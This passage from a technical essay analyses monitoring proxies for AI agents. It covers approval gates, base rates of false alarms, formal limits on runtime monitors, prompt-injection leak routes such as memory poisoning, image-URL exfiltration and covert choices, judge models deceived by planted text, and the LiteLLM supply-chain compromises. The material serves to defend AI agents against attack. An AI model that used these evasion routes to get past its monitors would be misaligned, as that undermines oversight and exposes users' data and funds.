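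Jing found in testing that an early version of his gate checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval and then swap the file. The gate now takes a fingerprint of the file's exact bytes and checks that fingerprint again before running the file.

An approval also has to expire after one use, or it could authorise the same payment repeatedly. One of Jing's versions blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. Legitimate retries have to be handled separately. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an employee's request that the system saves just before the connection times out. When the agent resends the same request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

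Finally, the approval must require something the agent can't supply, such as a tap on the user's phone that unlocks a passkey (a cryptographic key stored there). A "yes" typed into a chat is weak evidence of the user's approval if the agent can write to that chat. In AgentForger, the attacker's text had switched approvals off, so the forged agent didn't need a false one.

These measures prove which call a person approved, but not that the person thought about it. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, flooding the approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time despite limits on the number of requests. Exact approvals can worsen approval fatigue, because ten calls need ten approvals. Each request may also look harmless by itself, so *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes displaying the combined effect of the pending and earlier calls, measured against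 the user's original policy.

### Checking only high-stakes actions

One reply to the base-rate argument is that a monitor needn't judge every chain. It could check only a few dangerous actions, such as payments to new accounts, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. Bayes' rule in its odds form makes the effect easy to calculate:

real alarms / false alarms = (attacks / honest chains) × (d / f).

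Suppose 500 of the company's 100,000 chains contain a high-stakes action, including 8 of the 10 attacks. With the original monitor, the ratio of real to false alarms in these chains is (8 / 492) × 95 ≈ 1.5, so most alarms are now real. The table shows the same calculation with less favourable numbers.

| What the monitor checks | Attacks detected | Honest chains flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
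|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 chains, 10 attacks | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 500 high-stakes chains, 8 attacks | 95% | 1% | 7.6 | 4.9 | 61% |
| The same 500, but only 1 attack | 95% | 1% | 0.95 | 5.0 | 16% |
| The same 500, 8 attacks, honest chains harder to recognise | 95% | 10% | 7.6 | 49 | 13% |
| The same 500, 8 attacks, with the payee rule's measured rates | 70% | 24% | 5.6 | 118 | 4.5% |

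The last two rows matter because honest high-stakes actions, such as a first payment to a new supplier, may look more like attacks than ordinary work does. The payee rule's 24% could be far from the rate at a real company, but a false alarm rate of 1% on such actions would be hard to achieve.

The reply is still largely right about the workload. Even in the last row, the monitor raises about 124 alarms a day instead of 1,009, and it can send each one to the person who ordered the payment, who may see only one or two a week. That makes exact, single-use approvals practical. The drawback is that the two attacks outside the high-stakes group raise no alarm.

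## What can such monitors not detect?

An operator who checks only high-stakes actions accepts missing some attacks, and could catch more of them by checking more chains. Other attacks would get past even a bug-free monitor that checked every call, because the information it uses is the same for the attack as for honest work. Still others succeed only because of where today's proxies sit and what they record, and better engineering could stop many of those.

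### A permitted recipient outside the company

The leaks that *DelegateGuard* missed in code review, where outsiders could read the agent's comments, are examples of a general limit that the paper proves.

Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a supplier's question about a delivery. The agent is allowed to email the supplier and use the order records. The supplier's message also contains a planted request for the prices the company pays other suppliers, which are in the same records.

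| | Honest reply | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and purpose | The user's agent, answering the supplier | The same |
| Operation | Send an email | The same |
| Data label | Order records | The same |
| Destination | The supplier | The same |
| Text | The delivery date | Other suppliers' prices |

Proposition 1 in *DelegateGuard* covers every monitor that decides from the entries in the first four rows and the chain of grants, and ignores the content and amount of data. For any destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders, there is a way to send secret content there that the monitor allows. The proof has four steps:

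1. The destination is permitted, so the monitor allows some honest message to it.
2. Replace the text of that message with the secret and leave everything else unchanged.
3. The monitor's decision depends only on what has stayed the same, so it allows the new message too.
4. An outsider can read what arrives at the destination and so learns the secret.

The paper says this works for "arbitrary secret content", but step 2 requires the secret to have the same label as data the agent may send. If trusted software reliably labels the payroll differently from the order records, the monitor can still keep the payroll from the supplier. Finer labels would protect more secrets, but somebody would have to define and maintain them.

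A limit on how much data the agent can send would help less. It could stop the agent from sending the whole price list, but not a single price or password, which fits into an ordinary reply.

The researchers also ran 26 attacks, most of them by agents that stayed within their granted rights. Eighteen leaked data without protection, and three did with DelegateGuard. In three further workflows with destinations that outsiders could read, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data despite DelegateGuard. When the researchers treated the legitimate destinations as internal, no attacks leaked data.

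### Why one run can't show whether a secret leaked

A monitor that reads the outgoing text could search it for prices. But a message can also reveal a secret without containing it. Suppose an agent knows whether the company plans to drop a supplier, and has to offer that supplier a call on Tuesday or Wednesday. Three agents might behave like this:

| | Day offered if the company is staying | Day offered if it is leaving | Does the day reveal the plan? |
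|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Tuesday | Tuesday | No |
| Agent B | Wednesday | Wednesday | No |
| Agent C | Tuesday | Wednesday | Yes |

A monitor that judges one run at a time should allow both runs of agent A and both runs of agent B, since neither agent reveals anything. But agent C's first run is identical to one of A's, and its second to one of B's. The monitor therefore allows both of C's runs, and a supplier who knows how C chooses can learn the plan from the day.

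Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), showed that this limit applies to any mechanism that watches a system's steps and stops it before it breaks a rule. Such a mechanism has only the current execution to go by. If Π is the set of a system's possible executions, the mechanism can enforce a policy P only if there is a test p for single executions such that

P(Π) holds exactly when p(σ) holds for every σ in Π.

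The mechanism also can't predict later steps, so it must stop an execution that already fails the test, even if those steps might have put it right. It must also reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. Together these conditions describe safety properties, such as "never send anything outside after reading a secret".

"No secret influenced this output" has no such test p, and so isn't a safety property, because whether it holds depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) calls rules that relate several executions "hyperproperties". *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides, gives another example of a rule that such monitors can't enforce: an average execution time of three seconds.

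Schneider adds that monitors can't enforce some safety properties this way either. "Answer every customer within an hour" is a plausible example, because stopping the agent doesn't prevent the deadline from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) describe later models by Ligatti and others in which a monitor can also insert and suppress actions, so it could send a holding reply before the hour is up. Even such a monitor couldn't tell from one run whether agent C's choice of day revealed anything.

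*Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* points out that stopping an execution can itself leak information to an attacker. If the monitor blocked agent C only when it offered Wednesday, the supplier could learn the plan from the missing offer.

### What content checks and labels recover

As Schneider notes, a monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than necessary. The ban on sending anything outside after reading a secret would stop agent C, but also the harmless agents A and B.

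Another method, mentioned in *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021), is secure multi-execution, which runs a program several times at different security levels. The public output comes from a copy that never received the secret, so the secret can't influence it. For an AI agent, this would require extra model runs, and the agent could never use the secret in a public message, even if the user wanted it to.

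Content checks catch the leaks that Proposition 1 describes, but the output monitor in the *DelegateGuard* tests also blocked most honest messages. It searched for a known marker in the secret text, which is easier than recognising a secret that the agent has reworded. It would have missed agent C, whose message contains only a day of the week.

Liu compared several ways of controlling data on real MCP servers, using scripted calls instead of a model. Per-call grants check whether the agent may use a destination. A session budget restricts where the agent may send anything after it has read sensitive data. With handles, the agent receives an identifier instead of the text, and the system checks the data's label when it transfers the text.

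| What the agent tries to do | Per-call grants | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a secret to a destination it may use, but not for secrets | Leaks | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Send out a secret whose text it already has | Leaks | Blocked | Leaks |
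| Copy out a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |

Handles gave the best balance in this test, but they have a drawback that the table doesn't show. In a separate test, the strictest version refused to display a confidential note even though displaying it was legitimate. None of the methods helped when the label was missing or wrong.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys strangers

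Banning all influence from secrets would rule out many useful agents. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times is supposed to reveal part of the calendar. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, therefore asks only whether an injection lets an attacker learn something the agent would not otherwise reveal.

Dongol compares the monitored agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. A leak occurs when an attacker gives two runs with different secrets the same input and observes a difference between them. The monitored agent is "relatively secure" if the reference agent can also leak the difference between the same two secrets, possibly in response to another input.

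Suppose the user has authorised the assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails only the instruction "send your calendar", and the assistant obeys. The assistant passes the test because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. If the email also asks for a password-reset code and the assistant sends it, the assistant fails because the reference agent never sends the code.

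A monitor can't make this comparison while the agent is working, because it requires two runs of each agent. Dongol instead proved results in advance for 25 small example agents, using the proof-checking program Isabelle. The main general result concerns a "fence" that, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, permanently revokes every tool an injected instruction could call. Any injected call is then silently refused, and the attacker observes only what the reference agent would have revealed.

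This fence theorem holds for every plan, but it assumes that each injection is a single call, that secrets and refusals don't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker can't observe timing. The kind of automaton that tracks whether an agent has read a secret can also implement a fence. The drawback is that an agent asked to answer an email can't do so if the fence has revoked the sending tool.

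The verdicts on other defences depend heavily on details:

| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The plan revokes the sending tool before the first untrusted read | Passes | An injected message can't go out |
| The plan revokes it after that read | Fails | An injected message can go out first |
| The agent may send one message, and the plan sends it before reading the email | Passes | No message is left for an injection |
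| The same limit, but the plan sends its message after reading | Fails | An injected message can use up the limit |
| The user approves the next message, whatever it contains | Fails | An injected message can use the approval |
| The user approves the exact message | Passes, unless the attacker can observe timing | Only the approved text can go out |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | Fails | The model may ignore the marks |
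| A separate model reads untrusted text, without data labels | Fails | It can put private notes into an answer that the plan sends |
| The same arrangement with data labels | Passes, unless the attacker can see refused requests | The monitor refuses any reply based on private notes, including the honest one |

The label check missed a leak in another example, which resembles agent C. The plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on an answer from the model that reads untrusted text. Both numbers are public, so they pass the check, but an injection can make the choice depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL, the system that keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, has a strict mode that also labels such choices, but Dongol did not model it.

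A monitor that refuses every call passes the test, so passing doesn't mean the agent is useful. The test can also accept a much larger disclosure than the user intended. Suppose the plan lets an attacker guess a secret and learn only whether the guess is right. An injection that sends the whole secret still passes, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would distinguish them. Dongol defines a stricter version of the test that rejects this injection.

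The results also exclude many of the agents people use, because they apply only when a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. In the usual agent cycle, the model chooses each call after receiving the last result, so there is no fixed plan and therefore no reference agent. Actions that reveal no information, such as paying an attacker's invoice, also fall outside the framework.

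### Actions that never cross the proxy

These limits apply even if every action passes through the monitor, but existing proxies often don't cover every action. Dongol's proofs no longer apply if the agent runs a browser that the monitor doesn't control. Liu doesn't claim to cover every file operation, network connection or route through an outside MCP server.

A proxy that handles only tool calls cannot detect leaks that happen without one. For example, a chat application may automatically load an image when it displays the agent's answer. The image's web address can contain the user's data, which the attacker's server receives with the request for the image.

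A proxy also can't observe what a tool's server does after accepting a call. In the Instagram case, the faulty address check was in the software behind the support assistant. A proxy in front of that software would have needed its own copy of the registered addresses to stop the takeovers.

*DelegateGuard* recommends combining a monitor with network rules that prevent agents from opening direct connections to arbitrary addresses. This closes many of these routes, but the operator then has to decide which addresses the agents need for their ordinary work.

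### Chains that cross sessions or agents

A monitor that starts each session with an empty record can miss an attack that takes several days. Suppose an agent reads the payroll on Monday and copies part of it into its notes. On Tuesday it opens the notes and emails them to an outsider. If the notes have no label, the monitor has no record on Tuesday that they contain payroll data.

Attackers can also plant instructions in one session for use in another. Dongol describes SpAIware, a reported attack in which a document or web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, that instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's messages.

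In Dongol's model of this attack, the fence restored the agent's tools at the start of each session and treated its stored memory as trusted. The agent leaked data in the second session, even though the new session had cleared its context. Treating the memory as untrusted prevents the leak, but the agent then loses the fenced tools as soon as it loads its memory. An agent that loads its memory at the start of every conversation will rarely be able to use those tools.

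Two agents can divide a chain in the same way. One reads a secret and saves it in a shared folder, and the other sends the file out. If each agent has its own proxy and the proxies don't share records, each proxy records only half the chain. In the *DelegateGuard* tests, having a second agent forward what the first had stored didn't open a new route, because the second agent wasn't allowed to send data to other outside destinations. But those tests used one monitor for both agents and their shared memory.

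### Calls whose meaning the proxy can't read

A proxy can't tell from a click's coordinates which button the agent will press. It has to interpret a screenshot, as the guardrail against visual confused deputies does, and it can misread the image. The *DelegateGuard* tests avoided this problem because agents submitted their actions as structured text that the monitor could parse.

Even a readable call can have an effect that its name doesn't suggest. In another of Dongol's examples, a planted program reads one of two web pages, depending on a secret. The agent only reads a page, but an attacker who runs the server can see which one it requested and so learns the secret. A monitor that restricts sending but allows all reading would miss this leak. Dongol therefore recommends restricting reads as well, which seriously limits an agent whose job is to search the web.

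### Requests that the policy wrongly permits

A proxy that receives every call and interprets it correctly can still allow an attack if its policy is wrong. In the *DelegateGuard* tests, when the policy included one extra outside address, the monitor stopped only the attacks in which an agent acted after the user had cancelled its task.

The researchers tried ten faulty versions of the policy and labels. Three blocked every honest action, two let most attacks through without blocking any honest work, and five made no difference in this test.

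False alarms also give operators a reason to loosen a policy. Liu examined 241 refused write calls to find out whether trivial differences, such as date format or capitalization, had caused the refusals. Tolerating those differences would not have changed any of the decisions, while approving all 241 calls would have let four attacks succeed. An operator who wants fewer refusals therefore has to decide which substantive differences to accept, and each decision could permit an attack.

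Monitors tested only on fixed attacks also tend to do worse against attackers who adapt. Dongol cites a study in which such attackers bypassed twelve defences.

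## Can the proxy itself become a confused deputy?

A monitoring proxy that holds the keys to an agent's tools is also a deputy. It acts at the request of many clients, and its keys usually permit more than any one client is allowed to do. It can therefore meet all four of Gallo's conditions for a confused deputy. Moving the keys from the agent to the proxy stops the agent from bypassing the checks, but it makes the proxy a more valuable target.

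### A consent that benefits the wrong client

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, which covers the July 2026 version of the protocol, describes an attack on an "MCP proxy server", a server that connects MCP clients to an outside service, such as an online calendar. A monitoring proxy that logs in to outside services for its clients is in the same position, though an MCP proxy server doesn't have to monitor anything.

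The attack exploits the ordinary OAuth login. An application sends the user's browser to the outside service with a client ID that identifies the application. The service asks the user for consent, then sends the browser back with a short-lived authorisation code. The application exchanges this code for an access token.

Four conditions make the attack possible:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the outside service, whichever client it is acting for.
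- The proxy lets new clients register automatically and gives each its own ID.
- The outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first consent, and later skips the consent screen if it finds the cookie.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each client before sending the browser to the outside service.

Suppose Alice uses her calendar through a proxy that the calendar service knows as "mcp-proxy".

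1. Alice connects her usual assistant and approves "mcp-proxy" on the consent screen. The service stores its cookie.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own website as the place to send codes.
3. The attacker sends Alice a link that starts a login for the new client.
4. Alice clicks the link. The calendar service receives a request from "mcp-proxy" with the old cookie, skips the consent screen, and sends a code to the proxy.
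5. The proxy exchanges the code for a token to Alice's calendar. It then creates its own code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's website.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token to the proxy, and uses Alice's calendar through it.

The calendar token never leaves the proxy, and the calendar service's own check passes correctly. It checks whether

(Alice, mcp-proxy) ∈ consents,

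which is true. But nobody checks whether

(Alice, attacker's client) ∈ consents.

No language model takes part in this attack, so a model that resists prompt injection would make no difference.

The Model Context Protocol deprecated automatic registration in July 2026, but its rules keep deprecated features available for at least twelve months. Proxies that still support automatic registration remain exposed if they meet the other three conditions.

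### What each remedy fixes

The protocol requires three main remedies. The rules on tokens also appear in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

| Remedy | What the proxy must do | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for each client | Ask Alice about a new client before sending her browser to the calendar service | Treating consent for the proxy as consent for every client |
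| Tokens for one named recipient | Reject tokens that were not issued for the proxy | Accepting a token that Alice's client obtained for another service |
| No passing on of a client's token | Use a separate token for the outside service | Leaving the outside service unsure who is calling and who checked the token |

Requiring Alice's consent for each client stops the calendar attack. The proxy keeps a list of the clients Alice has approved and checks it before step 4. If the client is new, the proxy displays the client's name, the permissions it requests, and the address that will receive the code, so that Alice can refuse.

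The proxy also uses a random, single-use value to match the returning browser to the login it started. It must store this value in the browser only after Alice approves the client. If it stored the value earlier, an attacker could craft a link that skipped the consent page, and the returning code would still pass this check.

Per-client consent depends on identifying the client reliably. Under the replacement for automatic registration, a client identifies itself with a web address where its developer publishes a description. This proves who controls the website, but not which program on Alice's computer is waiting for the code. A malicious program there could present a well-known assistant's description, and the consent page would show the assistant's name. The attacker would first have to get a program running on her computer, which is much harder than sending a link.

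The second remedy prevents someone who controls one service from reusing its users' tokens at another. The third gives each service a token issued for that service, so the service can apply its own limits and keep a clear log. But the proxy then has to hold tokens for the outside services, potentially for many users, so a thief who broke into the proxy could steal more.

None of these remedies checks individual actions. If Alice has approved her assistant and a planted email causes it to send her calendar to a stranger, her consent and both tokens are still valid, so the proxy also needs per-call authorisation.

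### Fetching an address for an attacker

An attacker can also exploit a proxy's position in a company's network. During login, an MCP server can tell a client where to look up the login details. A gateway is a client of the servers behind it, so a malicious server can give it an address inside the company's network that the gateway can reach but the attacker can't.

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets the proxy to send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The most dangerous target is the internal address where a cloud machine gets its own credentials. The response may reach the attacker through error messages or later requests.

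The Model Context Protocol recommends blocking internal addresses and checking every redirect. Checking a website's name once isn't enough, because an attacker can point the name to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal one afterwards. An outbound proxy that blocks internal addresses is a stronger defence because it controls the actual connection.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

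An attacker who can steal the proxy's keys doesn't need to confuse it. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which applications send requests to different AI models. Its database stores the keys for the model providers. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) quotes Deepak Gupta calling an AI gateway "a vault of other people's keys".

Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) traces the March compromise to Trivy, a security scanner. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, which LiteLLM's build system installed automatically. This let the group steal the tokens for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. On March 24, the group used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

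LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that both versions were available for about 40 minutes. The malware searched infected machines for cloud credentials, server keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers.

This was a supply-chain compromise, not a confused deputy attack. The thieves copied credentials they could use themselves, so they didn't have to get a program to use its authority for them.

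The incident is also only partial evidence about gateways. LiteLLM says the official container image of its proxy was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. Much of the stolen data came from build machines, which test and package software automatically and often hold many credentials. According to GitGuardian, the malware also took model keys and gateway settings from machines building AI software.

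### How many organisations did it affect?

The usual figure of about 2,500 organisations is not a count of confirmed victims. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) analysed a stolen archive of 433,909 files and linked 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK (2026) reported more than 2,500 organisations, but stressed that appearing in the data doesn't prove that an organisation was breached or had its data stolen.

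The two figures probably don't confirm each other independently. CloudSEK's dataset came from about 434,000 files, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026), which is almost exactly the size of Hudson Rock's archive. (CloudSEK's own announcement calls them 434,000 "pipelines", which makes the incident sound larger.)

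The total may be too high for LiteLLM alone. SOCRadar (2026) says data collection began with the Trivy compromise, five days before the malicious LiteLLM releases. The total may also be too low, because many files contain credentials but nothing that identifies their owner. LiteLLM's statement gives no number.

The stolen keys could stay useful for months. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont told one large technology company that its credentials were in the archive. The company said it had replaced them all, but when Beaumont tested them, as its disclosure policy allowed, almost all of them still worked.

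### One key that led to many others

A second compromise, in October 2026, shows the danger of concentrated credentials more clearly. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that LiteLLM ran an experimental platform on which AI agents proposed changes to code on GitHub. The platform held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. This token gave full control over every repository, although the agents only needed to propose changes.

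On May 27, somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the platform's master key. The company removed the file but didn't revoke the key. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the platform and take the owner's token. The attacker used that token to steal two engineers' tokens, and published another malicious version of LiteLLM on October 21.

This too was credential theft, but the platform was still an unsafe deputy because an attacker might have been able to use the owner's authority just by confusing one of its agents.

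Wiz, a security company, counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package (Martin, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, 2026). We can't tell from this count how many people lost credentials, since one automated system can download a package repeatedly. This time the malware also tried to read the credentials in the gateway's own database (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026).

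Help Net Security also reports that LiteLLM had found cases in which the coding agent Claude Code included a user's GitHub token in a response. A gateway that logged full responses would store the token too. LiteLLM at first suspected that the attacker had found the tokens in such logs, but later traced the theft to the master key. Any monitoring proxy that logs everything still carries this risk, so it should remove secrets before it writes to the log.

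### A language model as judge

Some proxies ask a language model to decide doubtful calls. This judge is also a deputy, because it has the authority to release a call. An attacker who lacks that authority may be able to use it by planting text that the judge reads. If the judge reads the same email as the agent, the attacker can use that email both to instruct the agent to make a payment and to falsely assure the judge that the finance department has approved it.

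A second model therefore adds less protection than it seems to. Suppose a planted text misleads the agent 10% of the time and the judge 10% of the time. If these failures were independent, the text would mislead both only 1% of the time. But the chance that matters is

P(agent misled) × P(judge misled | agent misled).

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent fails on 10% of attacks and the judge fails on 80% of those. Then 8% of attacks succeed. Correlated failures are plausible because both models read the same persuasive text and may have had similar training.

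One precaution is to hide tool results from the judge, as AlignmentCheck does. But the attacker's words can still reach the judge through the tool call, for instance in the body of an email that the agent tries to send. The judge also loses useful evidence, such as the invoice it would need to check whether the agent copied the account number correctly.

A firmer precaution is to limit what the judge can decide. In Kairos, for example, the judge can't overturn a fixed rule's refusal. If a judge can only refuse calls that the rules would otherwise allow, deceiving it gives the attacker no authority beyond those rules. An attacker could still provoke refusals to disrupt legitimate work, but that is usually less harmful than a false payment.

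### Designs that limit the damage

Several designs reduce what an attacker gains from a stolen or confused proxy.

| Design | What a thief can take from the proxy | What a confused proxy can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with permanent keys | Every key, usable until somebody revokes it | Anything the keys allow | Revoking a key can interrupt many tasks |
| Proxy without keys, plus a credential broker | No tool keys, but possibly the means to approve calls | Approve any call that the broker accepts | Another component to run and protect |
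| Short-lived credentials for each task | Credentials for the tasks now running | Misuse the rights of the current task | Constant issuing of new credentials |
| Fixed rules enforced by the service | Keys that can't override the rules | Harmful actions that the rules allow | Keeping the rules up to date |

In the second design, the proxy decides whether to allow a call and signs its decision. A credential broker, a separate program that holds the tool keys, checks that the signature covers this exact call, then adds the key and sends the call. Neither the proxy nor the agent has the keys. An attacker who takes over the proxy may be able to approve false calls, but only until the operator stops accepting the proxy's signatures. An attacker who stole the keys themselves could use them without the broker until somebody revoked each one.

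The broker is also a deputy, and it would be easy to misuse if it acted on every approval, so it needs its own limits on who may request what. It can be much simpler than the proxy, though, because it doesn't have to read emails or interpret a chain of actions.

Short-lived credentials reduce the value of a single theft. If a company runs 1,000 tasks a day and each credential lasts 15 minutes, the average number valid at any moment is

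1,000 × 15 / 1,440 ≈ 10.

A thief who copied the proxy's memory once would get about ten credentials, each limited to one task, but malware that stayed for a day could collect all 1,000 and use each one before it expired. After the October compromise, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the malicious release. Credentials that lasted 15 minutes would have expired by then, but a faster attacker could have used them. The system that issues the credentials also needs a long-lived key, which the company has to keep away from the proxy.

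Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived tokens, and its guidance also tells clients to start with few permissions and request more when they need them. Two details work against this. If a server doesn't specify which permissions a client needs at first, the client requests all those the server lists. And when a later step needs new permissions N, the client requests

S ∪ N,

where S is the set it has already requested. The permissions therefore accumulate during the work, so a company that wants separate credentials for each task has to make its clients start again with a small set each time.

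Fixed rules are the best protection for high-stakes actions such as payments, because they can work even when the proxy approves the wrong call. A bank could refuse any transfer from the company to an account outside an approved list, whoever presents the key. This would stop an attacker from sending money to a new account, as long as the proxy's key can't change the list, but it wouldn't stop a false payment to an approved supplier.

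LiteLLM's October compromise shows why that condition matters. LiteLLM normally required an account tied to a physical device in its office to approve each release, but that week it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used two stolen tokens to do both. But Wang concedes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. The company would need a separate login for the bank's list that neither the agent nor the proxy can use, and somebody would have to update the list whenever a supplier changed its account.
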